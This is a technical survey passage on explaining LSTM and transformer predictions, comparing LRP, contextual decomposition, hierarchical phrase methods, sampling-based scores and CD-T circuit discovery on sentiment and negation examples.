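People still use LSTMs as parts of larger networks, and recent work on explaining these doesn't follow one rule either. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which combines an LSTM with attention to predict how much longer a machine will last, leaves the gates out. It divides the relevance of each hidden unit $h$ among the input features $f$ in proportion to the absolute weights,

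$$\frac{|w_{f,h}|}{\sum_{f'} |w_{f',h}|}.$$

This formula contains neither the gates nor the input. A feature therefore receives the same share whatever its value, even zero, so the LSTM's part of the explanation describes the trained weights more than the individual prediction.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) calculates, layer by layer inside the LSTM cell, the share of each neuron's relevance that came from each neuron below, scaled so that the shares add up to 1. Combining the shares along a path gives the relevance of the whole path, and from there the relevance of any set of neurons. Unlike a single number per input, path scores could show whether an input such as the moneybag mattered through a gate or through a signal, but only if the rule for products gives the gate a share.

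*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which aims to work on any architecture. It runs on the graph of operations that a deep-learning library records to compute gradients. Starting at the output, it processes each operation after all the relevance from later operations has arrived. The graph records a gated product as an ordinary multiplication and doesn't mark which factor was meant as the gate. To apply signal-take-all, a tool would need some other clue, such as which factor came from a sigmoid. That would work for a standard LSTM, but in the LSTMs redesigned for LRP both factors come from sigmoids.

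## How are interactions between words measured?

LRP gives each word one score, whichever rule it uses for the gates, so the effect of "not" on "good" is mixed into the word scores. Measuring that effect directly requires a score for the phrase "not good" as well as scores for its words.

### The phrase minus its parts

Write $\phi(A)$ for the score that a method gives to a phrase $A$. The interaction score of two neighbouring phrases is what remains of their joint score after subtracting their separate scores:

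$$I(A, B) = \phi(AB) - \phi(A) - \phi(B).$$

Murdoch and colleagues applied this subtraction to CD scores to study negation. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) connects it to game theory, where the same difference measures how much more two groups of players gain together than separately. A score of zero means that the score of the combined phrase equals the sum of the two phrases' separate scores.

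For "not good", CD gives an interaction score of −0.25. In the cell state, the subtraction leaves exactly the cross-term of −0.30, which the final tanh changes to −0.25. When the network was run on each word alone, the interaction score was −0.28.

| Method | "not" | "good" | "not good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network run on each part alone | −0.36 | +0.45 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| CD | −0.37 | +0.42 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
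| Leave-one-out | −0.64 | +0.17 | −0.20 | +0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.55 | +0.35 | −0.20 | 0 |
| LRP (signal-take-all) | −0.38 | +0.18 | −0.20 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives an interaction score of the right size but the wrong sign. For a two-word phrase, each word's score includes the whole interaction, and the phrase's score also includes it once. Subtracting both word scores from the phrase score therefore leaves the interaction with its sign reversed.

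This happens in every network. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, start from a four-term difference,

$$\gamma(A, B, S) = f(S \cup \{A, B\}) - f(S \cup \{A\}) - f(S \cup \{B\}) + f(S),$$

where $f(S)$ is the network's output when only the words in $S$ are present. If $S$ is the rest of the sentence, the leave-one-out interaction is exactly $-\gamma$, so anyone who computes interactions from leave-one-out scores has to reverse the sign. Chen and colleagues take $f$ to be the probability of the predicted class and average $\gamma$ over different sets $S$ of neighbouring phrases. "Not good" has no neighbours, so only one term remains, and on the score it is −0.28.

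Integrated gradients, cell decomposition, gradient × input and LRP score only individual words. A phrase's score under these methods is usually the sum of its words' scores, which makes the interaction score zero whatever the network computes. Of the four methods that Murdoch and colleagues compared with CD, only leave-one-out could therefore produce nonzero interaction scores.

### "Not bad" in the same network

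The sign of an interaction is easy to misread. If "bad", with an embedding of −2, replaces "good", "not" again nearly closes the input gate, so "bad" adds −0.18 to the memory instead of −0.48. The network scores "not" alone at −0.36, "bad" alone at −0.45 and "not bad" at −0.51. It rates the phrase as worse than either word, so it does not capture the phrase's meaning.

Contextual decomposition (CD) scores "not" at −0.35, "bad" at −0.44 and the phrase "not bad" at −0.51. The phrase's score is less negative than the sum of the two word scores, so the interaction score is positive (+0.27, calculated before rounding). Here a positive score means only that "not" weakened "bad", because the phrase is still negative. Showing that a network reverses a word's meaning requires reporting the phrase's own score along with the interaction.

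### Phrases that disagree with their sentence

Murdoch and colleagues tested phrase scores on two LSTMs. One was their SST classifier, which had 87.2% accuracy. The other was trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews to separate four- and five-star reviews from one- and two-star reviews, and had an error of 4.6%. A logistic regression on n-grams (runs of consecutive words) had an error of 5.7% on Yelp, so most of those reviews can be classified correctly without an LSTM. To save computation, they explained only a random subset of Yelp reviews of at most 40 words.

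The main example is "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase that contains a strongly positive word. The logistic regression's coefficient for "favorite" is in the 93rd percentile, but all four older methods rated the word as neutral or highly negative in this context. Contextual decomposition (CD) rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. It separated the parts of "not worth the time" similarly.

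The negative scores for "favorite" aren't necessarily wrong. Jin and colleagues explain that occlusion can give "interesting" a negative score after "not" because removing the word makes the sentence less negative. That score correctly measures the effect of removing the word, whereas CD is meant to measure what a phrase contributes without its context.

To see whether the example was typical, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp data for phrases of up to five words that the n-gram model scored above 1.5 in absolute value and that contained a part with strongly opposite sentiment. The scores of the positive and negative parts were clearly separated under CD but had nearly the same distribution under every other method. Murdoch and colleagues show this in plots and give no statistic.

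For longer phrases, the contextual decomposition paper uses SST reviews in which a phrase takes up between one third and two thirds of the text and has the opposite label to the whole review. One such review praises Robin Tunney's looks and acting, then complains about the roles she picks. According to the paper, a good method should give the positive phrases positive scores and the negative phrases negative scores, even though the whole reviews have the opposite sentiment.

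They measured the separation with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_s \big[F_{-}(s) - F_{+}(s)\big],$$

where $F_{-}(s)$ is the share of negative phrases with a score of at most $s$ and $F_{+}(s)$ is the same share for positive phrases. It is 1 if some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| CD | 0.74 |
| Gradient × input | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 |
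| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 |

Cell decomposition gets 0 because it tended to score the negative phrases higher than the positive ones, and the one-sided statistic only measures separation in the expected direction. The statistic also doesn't depend on whether scores are above or below zero, so a method could give every phrase a negative score and still reach 1, as long as the positive phrases were less negative. Besides its low separation, integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score, which is a serious fault in a heatmap that colours by sign.

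CD scores 0.74 and gradient × input scores 0.61, a smaller gap than the examples suggest. Murdoch and colleagues don't report how many phrases met their criteria, so it is hard to tell how stable the gap is. They note that gradient × input and leave-one-out, which came closest to CD here, were the weakest methods when they compared word scores with a logistic regression.

### Is a phrase label the right answer?

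Arras and colleagues object that SST's phrase labels and n-gram scores ignore the rest of the sentence, and the objection applies here too. By the end of the Robin Tunney review, an LSTM may have discounted much of the opening praise, and a faithful explanation would then have to show that. Tests of this kind favour methods that score a phrase as if it stood alone, which is close to what CD is built to do.

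If that is the target, a much simpler method is to feed the phrase to the network by itself and read off the score. Jin and colleagues tried this and called it Direct Feed. They trained an LSTM on SST sentences without the phrase labels, then correlated each method's phrase scores with those labels.

| Method | Correlation with phrase labels |
|---|---|
| Direct Feed | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.54 |
| Occlusion | 0.49 |
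| CD | 0.47 |

Of the four methods, CD agrees least with the phrase labels. GradSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, agrees with them better, even though it adds up word scores and so can't represent interactions. Agreement with phrase labels is therefore poor evidence that a method has captured interactions. This doesn't contradict the result of Murdoch and colleagues, who picked out phrases whose labels conflict with their sentence's label, where adding up word scores is most likely to fail. Jin and colleagues used every phrase in the grammatical tree, and most of those don't conflict with their sentence.

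### Negation in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

The negation experiment tests interactions more directly. Murdoch and colleagues searched the SST training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that split into two parts in the grammatical tree. The first part had to contain a negation such as "not", "n't", "never", "lacks" or "nobody" in its first two words, and the second part had to have positive or negative sentiment. Because the sentiment labels are noisy, the search also included some phrases whose second part was neutral but contained a positive or negative phrase.

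For each phrase containing a negation, they subtracted the CD scores of the negation and of the negated part from the CD score of the whole phrase. They sorted the results by the label of the whole phrase, so "isn't a bad film" is a positive negation and "isn't very interesting" a negative one. For comparison, they computed the interactions in all phrases of fewer than five words.

With CD, the positive and negative negations formed clearly separate groups at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions, while with leave-one-out the two groups overlapped noticeably around zero. Reversing the sign of every leave-one-out score would not reduce this overlap. These results support the view that the LSTM treats negations differently from ordinary word pairs and that CD detects this better than leave-one-out.

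Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the LSTM learned a negation mechanism. That seems fair for negative negations, but the positive ones need more evidence, because a network that merely weakens "bad" after "not" also produces a positive interaction. People assigned the labels that defined the groups, and the LSTM may not have scored every phrase labeled positive as positive.

Other LSTMs handled negated negative words badly. When Arras and colleagues put negations in front of negative words, their five-class network classified 81% of the pairs as negative, 18% as very negative and only 1% as neutral. They suspect that such phrases are rarer in the training data and in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues show an LSTM that misread a positive review because it missed the interaction between "not" and "bad" in "not a bad", while BERT, a transformer, picked it up. Murdoch and colleagues may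 have had a better network, or at least easier phrases, since theirs came from real sentences that the LSTM had seen in training. We can't tell which from the interaction scores alone.

CD also represents an interaction as a vector, the beta part of the last hidden state, which describes more than the interaction's size. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors for every word and every two-word interaction in the training and validation sets, then found nearest neighbours by the angle between vectors. The neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". "Very funny" was close to "surprisingly sweet". They present this as anecdotal evidence, but it suggests that the network processes different negations in similar ways.

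### Building a tree of phrases

Most of the 210 phrases in a 20-word sentence are of no interest. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, developed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) to decide which ones to show. It builds phrases up from single words:

1. Compute the CD score of each word and put all the words in a queue, ordered by score.
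2. Take the top entries off the queue and add them to the tree. A setting, fixed at 90 for text, determines how close to the highest score an entry must be.
3. Extend each phrase just taken by one adjacent word, on the left or on the right. These longer phrases are the candidates.
4. Give each candidate a joining score, which is its own CD score minus the CD score of the phrase it grew from, and put it in the queue.
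5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the tree includes every word of the sentence.

Suppose the two-word network is scored for the negative class, which reverses the signs. "Not" then scores +0.37 and "good" scores −0.42, so "not" leaves the queue first. Its only candidate is "not good", with a joining score of 0.20 − 0.37 = −0.17. This is higher than −0.42, so "not good" leaves next, and the procedure stops because the tree now includes both words. "Good" is never added to the tree as its own phrase, although the display shows every word's score in its bottom row.

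The joining score, which Singh and colleagues call a CD interaction, differs from the interaction score defined above because it doesn't subtract the score of the added word. For "not good", the joining score is −0.17 when the phrase grows from "not" and +0.62 when it grows from "good", while the interaction score for the negative class is +0.25 either way. A candidate can therefore reach the top of the queue just because its new word has a strong score on its own.

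Chen and colleagues' method, HEDGE, instead starts with the whole sentence and repeatedly cuts it where the two sides interact least, until only words are left. They found that building up from words worked worse, which they attribute to errors accumulating from the many small steps at the bottom. In "a waste of good performance", the bottom-up version of their method connected "waste" with "good" only at the very top. HEDGE's printed formula cuts at the lowest signed interaction, so two phrases that strongly undercut each other would count as weakly connected and be among the first it splits.

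Singh and colleagues used ACD to diagnose an error of an LSTM with 86.2% accuracy on SST. The tree correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The error appeared only when the two phrases were joined and the combined score was positive. Singh and colleagues suggest that the LSTM had learned a false positive interaction between the phrases. However, a strong positive score plus a weaker negative one would also give a positive total without any interaction. Subtracting the phrases' separate scores from the combined score would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this.

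They also averaged the phrase scores over the whole validation set to list the words and phrases that most affect the LSTM's predictions. The top negative phrases included "conspicuously lacks." and "ultimately a pointless endeavour.", and the top negative words included "sleep". Treating "sleep" as negative makes sense in film reviews but would be misleading in almost any other text.

### Do the trees help people?

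Singh and colleagues surveyed eleven graduate students at their institution, all of whom had taken a machine learning class, to compare ACD with CD, integrated gradients and occlusion. The survey covered SST and two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs).

In one task, the students saw explanations of two predictions from each of two networks and had to identify the more accurate network. The weaker network was a copy of the better one with some weights shuffled. For SST, shuffling 25% of the weights lowered the accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each network was right on one of the two examples and wrong on the other, so the students couldn't choose the one with more correct predictions. Each student answered three questions per method and dataset, which makes 33 answers for each combination.

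On SST, only ACD and CD did better than guessing. ACD was significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion but not CD, so the tree gave no measurable improvement over the plain CD scores. On MNIST, the methods performed similarly. On ImageNet, only ACD did better than guessing, but its differences from the other methods were not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

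In the other task, the students ranked four explanations of the same correct prediction by how much each made them trust the network. ACD ranked highest on SST and ImageNet, with p-values below 0.005 and an average rank of 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet. This result is much clearer than the one from the task of finding the better network, where ACD's advantage over CD on text was not significant. But that task has a correct answer, whereas the trust rankings measure plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

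Later groups also compared methods, and each found that its own performed best. Jin and colleagues repeated the trust ranking with two modified methods. People ranked one significantly above ACD for a transformer trained on SST, and the other significantly above CD and Direct Feed for an LSTM that extracts relations between people and organisations from text. In the correlation test with phrase labels, ACD scored 0.19 on the LSTM, against 0.47 for CD. Singh and colleagues had changed some of CD's rules to suit image networks, and they report that the changes had little effect on their SST and MNIST models, which is hard to reconcile with ACD's much lower score.

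Chen and colleagues asked nine crowd workers to guess an LSTM's predictions for 100 IMDB film reviews. For each review, the workers saw only the word or phrase that an explanation method scored highest, cut to at most five words. The correct answer was the LSTM's own prediction, so it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the film. The workers guessed correctly in 89% of cases with HEDGE, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD.

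The HEDGE paper also tests whether the words of the top phrase work together. It moves them to random places in the sentence and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls, averaged over 100 shuffles. For the LSTM on SST, the drop was 0.020 with HEDGE's phrases and 0.015 with ACD's. On IMDB, it was 0.050 and 0.038. For BERT on SST, the drop with HEDGE's phrases was 0.124. Scattering the most important phrase barely changed the LSTMs' predicted probabilities, so on many reviews there may be little interaction for any method to find.

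None of these experiments compares an interaction score with an interaction known to be in the network. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, come closer to such a comparison by training models on artificial languages with known grammars until they perform perfectly. They report that some interaction methods recover the grammatical rules, but only under specific configurations.

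### What word-level relevance shows of negation

LRP scores only individual words, but the scores of words in short phrases follow regular patterns. To find these patterns, Arras and colleagues built phrases on which their five-class LSTM behaved as expected. They took the 50 words that the network rated most clearly positive and the 50 it rated most clearly negative. From published lists of 39 negations and 69 intensifiers, they kept the 8 negations and 29 intensifiers that the network classified as neutral on their own. They then combined these with the positive and negative words to form phrases.

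The network classified 60% of the pairs of a negation and a positive word as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. Arras and colleagues kept only the negations that turned at least 40% of their pairs negative ("neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor") and averaged the relevances over the 213 pairs that the network classified as negative. This set does not include "not", and pairs such as "nobody" plus an adjective are hardly natural English. Arras and colleagues treated the intensifiers similarly.

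| Phrase | Class explained | Average relevance, word by word | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation + positive word | negative | +2.5, −1.4 | 213 |
| Intensifier + positive word | very positive | +1.1, +4.5 | 347 |
| Intensifier + negative word | very negative | +0.8, +4.3 | 173 |
| Negation + intensifier + positive word | negative | +2.74, −0.34, −2.00 | 1,745 |

A negation's score has the opposite sign to that of the word it precedes, while an intensifier's score has the same sign as the following word's but is smaller. In the three-word phrases, the intensifier's score has the same sign as the positive word's and the opposite sign to the negation's. These patterns are easy to read and are what a person would hope to see.

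LRP's word scores don't measure interactions, because LRP scores a phrase by adding up the scores of its words. Here the sum is 2.5 − 1.4 = 1.1, and subtracting the word scores from the phrase score always leaves zero. A linear model that gave "never" a weight of 2.5 and "good" a weight of −1.4 for the negative class would produce the same heatmap without any interaction. The heatmap also includes only phrases that the network classified correctly, so it shows how relevance is distributed when the network handles negation correctly, but not how often it does.

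The phrases were built with negations that the network classified as neutral on their own, yet in the phrase the negation received a relevance of 2.5 for the negative class, which suggests an interaction. To measure it, one could compare each word's relevance in the phrase with its relevance alone. In the two-word network, "good" has a relevance of +0.45 alone and +0.18 in "not good", a change of −0.27, while the relevance of "not" changes by −0.01. These changes add up to the interaction, −0.28, because the relevances add up to the score in each run. This method takes a separate run for each word, and in real networks the biases and stabilisers would absorb part of the relevance.

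Arras and colleagues used informal comparisons of this kind to examine mistakes. Their network misclassified "it never fails to engage us", and the heatmap showed that "never" had contributed little to the prediction, though it did contribute in "never engages us". They suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed "never" in the first phrase. Similarly, the network accounted for the negation in "neither a must-see film" but classified "never a must-see film" as very positive.

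## Does a phrase's score depend on the words around it?

In the two-word network, context slightly changes the contextual decomposition (CD) score of "good", which is +0.42 after "not" and +0.45 without it. CD is supposed to isolate what a phrase contributes by itself. If it did so exactly, a phrase would get the same score in every sentence.

The difference comes from the final tanh, where the linearisation averages the increase from adding the phrase to zero with the increase from adding it to the context. The context's effect can be much larger. If the network reads "good" five times in a row, the first four words bring the cell state to +3.19, where the tanh is almost flat. The fifth "good" then raises the tanh by less than 0.001, so its CD score is +0.22, half of what the word scores alone. The score can't fall below half in this network, because the increase from zero always has half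 the weight in the average. In a full LSTM, the context can also affect the score in other ways, such as through the output gate, which CD does not decompose.

LRP's score for "good" changes far more, from +0.18 after "not" to +0.45 when the word appears alone. This isn't a defect, because LRP is only meant to divide up the score of one particular sentence.

### The case against CD

Jin and colleagues criticize CD for this dependence. They argue that an interaction score measures what a combination adds only if each part's score excludes the other part's effect. If the score of "good" already includes some of the effect of "not", subtracting it from the score of "not good" removes some of the effect that the interaction score should measure. The score of one part must therefore stay the same when different words replace the other part.

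In a tree of phrases, every phrase sooner or later combines with the rest of the sentence, so they extend the requirement to the whole context:

$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde x)$$

for any two sentences $x$ and $\tilde x$ that contain the phrase $p$. They call this context independence. They also require non-additivity, which means that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores.

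CD's scores for "not good" show that it is non-additive. According to the paper's abstract, CD lacks "the desired properties", but the paper only argues that it lacks context independence. CD's formula for the phrase's share of an activation function contains $\gamma$, the context's part, so the share can change whenever the context does. Agglomerative CD (ACD) also lacks context independence, but because of how it handles bias. It uses $\sigma(\beta)$ as the phrase's share of the activation, which doesn't contain $\gamma$, but it divides each layer's bias between the phrase and the context in proportion to $|W\beta|$ and $|W\gamma|$, so the phrase's share of the bias depends on the context.

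This proves that the dependence exists, but not that it is large. For "not good", the dependence only changes CD's interaction score from −0.28 to −0.25. A 10% error would rarely change how someone reads a heatmap, but the halved score of the fifth "good" might.

### Are these the right requirements?

The argument requires only that a method can give a phrase a score different from the sum of its words' scores when the network's computation calls for it. A phrase's score need not always differ from that sum, because in a linear model the sum is the correct score.

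Context independence is also stricter than the argument requires. Measuring how "not" and "good" interact requires a score for each that ignores the other, but both scores could still depend on the rest of the sentence. Suppose a network has learned that "unpredictable" is positive when it describes a thriller's plot and negative when it describes a car's brakes. A single score for the word would average the two uses and be inaccurate for both.

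Jin and colleagues largely accept this, writing that context independence turns their task into global explanation, which describes a network's average behaviour instead of one prediction. They argue that a tree of such scores can still explain a single prediction, because it shows where a phrase's score differs from the scores of its parts. Average scores are also useful for finding general rules. They extracted the pattern "a sister" followed by a person's name as a rule for siblings from an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations. CD failed to find the rule in the same example.

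Direct Feed is the simplest method that meets both requirements, since it runs the network on the phrase alone. Jin and colleagues object to it because sentence fragments are unlike the training data, so the network may respond to them oddly. To demonstrate this, they trained an LSTM on its usual sentences and also on isolated words with inverted labels, and its accuracy stayed the same.

They then compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear model that ignores word order, and phrase scores with the human labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). On this network, Direct Feed's correlations were −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, down from 0.68 and 0.56 on the normal LSTM. Their own two methods stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases. Direct Feed's scores accurately reflected how this network treats isolated words, but not how it treats the same words in a sentence.

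### Sampling other contexts

Their own methods keep the phrase and vary the words next to it. A language model proposes replacements for $N$ neighbouring words, and the phrase's score is the average effect of masking it:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat x_\delta}\big[s(x_{-\delta}; \hat x_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p\,; \hat x_\delta)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the network's score, $\hat x_\delta$ are the sampled neighbours, and $x_{-\delta}$ is the rest of the sentence, including the phrase. The notation $\setminus p$ means the phrase is masked.

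Sampling and occlusion (SOC) computes this average directly. It runs the network twice on each sampled context, once with the phrase and once with padding in its place. To score "good" in "not good", the language model samples replacements for "not". Suppose one sample in four is "not" and the others are neutral words with an embedding of 0. The effect of masking "good" is +0.17 after "not" and +0.45 after a neutral word, so "good" scores +0.38. If half of the samples were "not", it would score +0.31.

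Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) does the averaging inside the network. It first runs the network on the sampled sentences and records the input $h$ of every activation function. The phrase's share of the function's output is then

$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\big],$$

the average drop in the output when the phrase's part is taken out of the input. SCD treats the product of a gate and a signal in the same way:

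$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta_1 + \gamma_1) \odot (\beta_2 + \gamma_2) - \gamma_1 \odot \gamma_2\big].$$

SCD's treatment of gates changes CD more than its new activation rule does. When the context shifts a gate that multiplies the phrase's signal, CD leaves the effect of that shift out of beta, the phrase's part. SCD includes the average effect over the sampled contexts. If one sample in four is "not", the input gate for "good" averages 0.42 instead of 0.50. "Good" then adds 0.41 to the phrase's part of the memory and ends with a score of +0.37.

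Both methods depend partly on context, because words beyond the $N$ neighbours stay in place and affect which replacements the language model produces.

### Results on an LSTM and on BERT

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on a one-layer LSTM with 128 hidden units (82% accuracy on two-class SST) and on BERT (92%). Neither network was trained on the phrase labels. The table shows how well word scores correlate with the linear model's coefficients and how well phrase scores correlate with the human labels.

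| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Direct Feed | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| GradSHAP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| CD | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On the LSTM, SCD raises CD's phrase correlation from 0.47 to 0.57, but Direct Feed reaches 0.56 without a language model. On Yelp reviews, Direct Feed's word scores for the LSTM have a slightly higher correlation (0.79) than those of the two sampling methods, SCD (0.78) and SOC (0.77). The case for sampling is much stronger on BERT, where CD and Direct Feed do poorly. However, GradSHAP, which only adds up word scores, matches SCD on BERT's phrases.

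The linear model's coefficients and the human labels don't depend on the rest of the sentence, so both benchmarks favour context-independent scores. High correlations with these benchmarks therefore show that SCD and SOC scores are close to context-free. The correlations don't show whether such scores are faithful to a particular prediction.

Jin and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much CD's scores vary with context. When they averaged each word's scores over all 2,210 test sentences before computing the correlation, CD's correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.70 on the LSTM and from 0.23 to 0.36 on BERT. SOC's rose from 0.72 to 0.74 on the LSTM and stayed at 0.63 on BERT. We would expect this pattern if a good part of CD's word scores came from the surrounding words, more so in BERT.

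### What sampling costs

In these experiments, each phrase had 20 sampled contexts and $N$ was 10. SOC therefore needs 40 passes through the network per phrase. Scoring all 210 phrases of a 20-word sentence takes 8,400 passes, compared with 210 decomposed passes for CD. SCD needs 20 ordinary passes per phrase to record the activations, then one decomposed pass that averages over the 20 samples at every activation function. SOC and SCD also need a trained language model. Jin and colleagues report no run times, but describe their settings as a trade-off between efficiency and performance. The correlations rose with more samples and, up to a point, with more replaced words.

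The scores also depend on the language model, as the change from +0.38 to +0.31 for "good" illustrates. Jin and colleagues used an LSTM of the same size as the classifier, trained on the same data. The average is therefore over contexts typical of film reviews, and a model trained on other text would give different scores. They mention sampling from a masked language model as an alternative, but do not compare different language models.

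Replacing the neighbouring words with padding worked much worse than sampling them. Taking the contexts from actual occurrences of the phrase in the data worked about as well as sampling for words (0.73 on the LSTM), but less well for phrases (0.50), because most long phrases occur at most once.

### Splitting attention

CD's low scores on BERT suggest that rules made for LSTM gates don't carry over well to transformers. Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, designed a version for them called CD-T. Their first design splits only the value vectors and leaves the attention weights whole:

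$$\beta_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \beta^v_j, \qquad \gamma_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \gamma^v_j.$$

CD treats the LSTM's output gate in the same way, so if a context word makes the gate give the phrase more weight, the phrase's own score grows.

They used this design to score phrases with BERT models. They didn't check the phrase scores against a reference, but the top-scoring phrases on SST were sensible ("a beautiful madness", "but lead nowhere"). In a survey, eleven graduate students identified the more accurate of two models more often with CD-T than with LIME or SHAP, two widely used attribution methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as CD-T on SST and better on news articles.

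A revised version, by Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, also splits the attention weights. Attention compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from the others, and the new rule uses only the phrase's parts of both:

$$\beta_{\text{weights}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta_{\text{key}}^\top \beta_{\text{query}} / \sqrt{d_k}\big), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \beta_{\text{weights}}\, \beta_{\text{value}}.$$

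Gamma receives whatever isn't credited to the phrase. Suppose attention gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the phrase's values there are 1 and 0. The first design credits the phrase with 0.9. If the phrase contributes nothing to the query, the new rule takes the softmax of two zeros, which gives each position a weight of 0.5. The phrase then receives 0.5, and gamma receives the remaining 0.4. CD treats a half-open input gate similarly, crediting a phrase with its signal times the gate's starting value.

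With this rule, gamma can't affect the phrase's part of the attention weights. It still affects the phrase's part of the biases, because CD-T divides biases in proportion to $|W\beta|$ and $|W\gamma|$. ACD depends on context because it divides biases the same way, so CD-T isn't context-independent in Jin and colleagues' sense either.

### From phrases to circuits

Both versions of CD-T also change what the two parts stand for. Their main purpose is to find circuits, which are the subsets of a network's components that carry out a task. The beta part no longer belongs to a phrase but to an attention head, one of the units within an attention layer. For a head $s$ with output $a_x(s)$ on input $x$,

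$$\beta_s = a_x(s) - \mu(s), \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the head's average output on a reference dataset. CD's contrast between a phrase and its context thus becomes a contrast between what a head does on this input and what it usually does.

The reference data determine what counts as usual. In the indirect object identification test, a language model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The reference sentences use three random names instead. A head's average over them then reflects its behavior in any sentence of this form, and beta contains the part that depends on the particular names and on which one is repeated.

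The search for a circuit runs backwards from the output:

1. Split the output of each head as above and propagate both parts forward to the target, which is at first the model's output.
2. Score each head by its effect on the target. At the output this is usually the task's own measure applied to beta, and for targets inside the network it is the ratio $\lVert\beta\rVert_1 / \lVert\gamma\rVert_1$.
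3. Add the highest-scoring heads to the circuit and remove any whose removal improves the circuit's performance.
4. Make the selected heads the new targets and repeat until the circuit performs about as well as the full model or stops improving.

Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T with two other automatic methods on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. ACDC tests connections by replacing activations and measuring the effect, and EAP estimates these effects from gradients. CD-T's ranking of heads agreed with the hand-made circuits with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. EAP was about as fast as CD-T and only slightly less accurate on two of the tasks.

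The faithfulness test checks whether a CD-T circuit is more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits. The abstract instead says the circuits are "80% more faithful" than random circuits, which is a different claim. CD-T's circuits passed the test against random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size, although they contained only 0.4% to 31% of its components. They also matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than EAP needed. Circuits found by hand did better than those found by CD-T or EAP at the same size.

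The hardest task was predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. On examples that the full model always got right, CD-T's circuit was right 57% of the time and the hand-made circuit 54%. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the networks (GPT-2 small and a four-layer model without feed-forward layers) are small and the tasks artificial.

The earlier paper used messier data, 2,907 pathology reports of prostate cancer patients. CD-T's circuit recovered 46.0% of the full model's score for the correct class. The circuit found by path patching, an older method, recovered 41.9%, and random heads recovered about 1%. But CD-T's circuit had 30 heads and path patching's had 18, so CD-T's small advantage may come from its circuit's larger size.

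### Uses in 2026

Ordinary text has no obvious counterpart to the reference sentences with random names. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, faced this problem when looking for sentiment circuits in Llama-3.2 models with Indonesian text. They averaged each head's output over equal numbers of examples from each class so that the average would not be biased towards one label.

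They also replaced the ratio score because it has no sign, so a head that works against the correct answer can rank as high as one that supports it. With $K$ labels, their score at the output is the head's contribution $\beta_c$ to the correct label minus its average contribution to the others:

$$R = \beta_c - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq c} \beta_k.$$

The resulting circuit contained an average of 63 of the 512 heads in the one-billion-parameter model. With only these heads active and the others set to their averages, the model kept 81% of its accuracy on Indonesian, compared with 43% for random heads from outside the circuit. Setting the circuit's heads to their averages lowered accuracy by 53%, compared with 14% for the random heads.

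In the three-billion-parameter model, the circuit's heads accounted for a 54% drop, but the heads with the most negative scores still accounted for a 31% drop. Selecting heads by signed score can therefore miss some that the model relies on. Hsu and colleagues had found the unsigned score useful because it let them find heads that count against the right answer in the names task.

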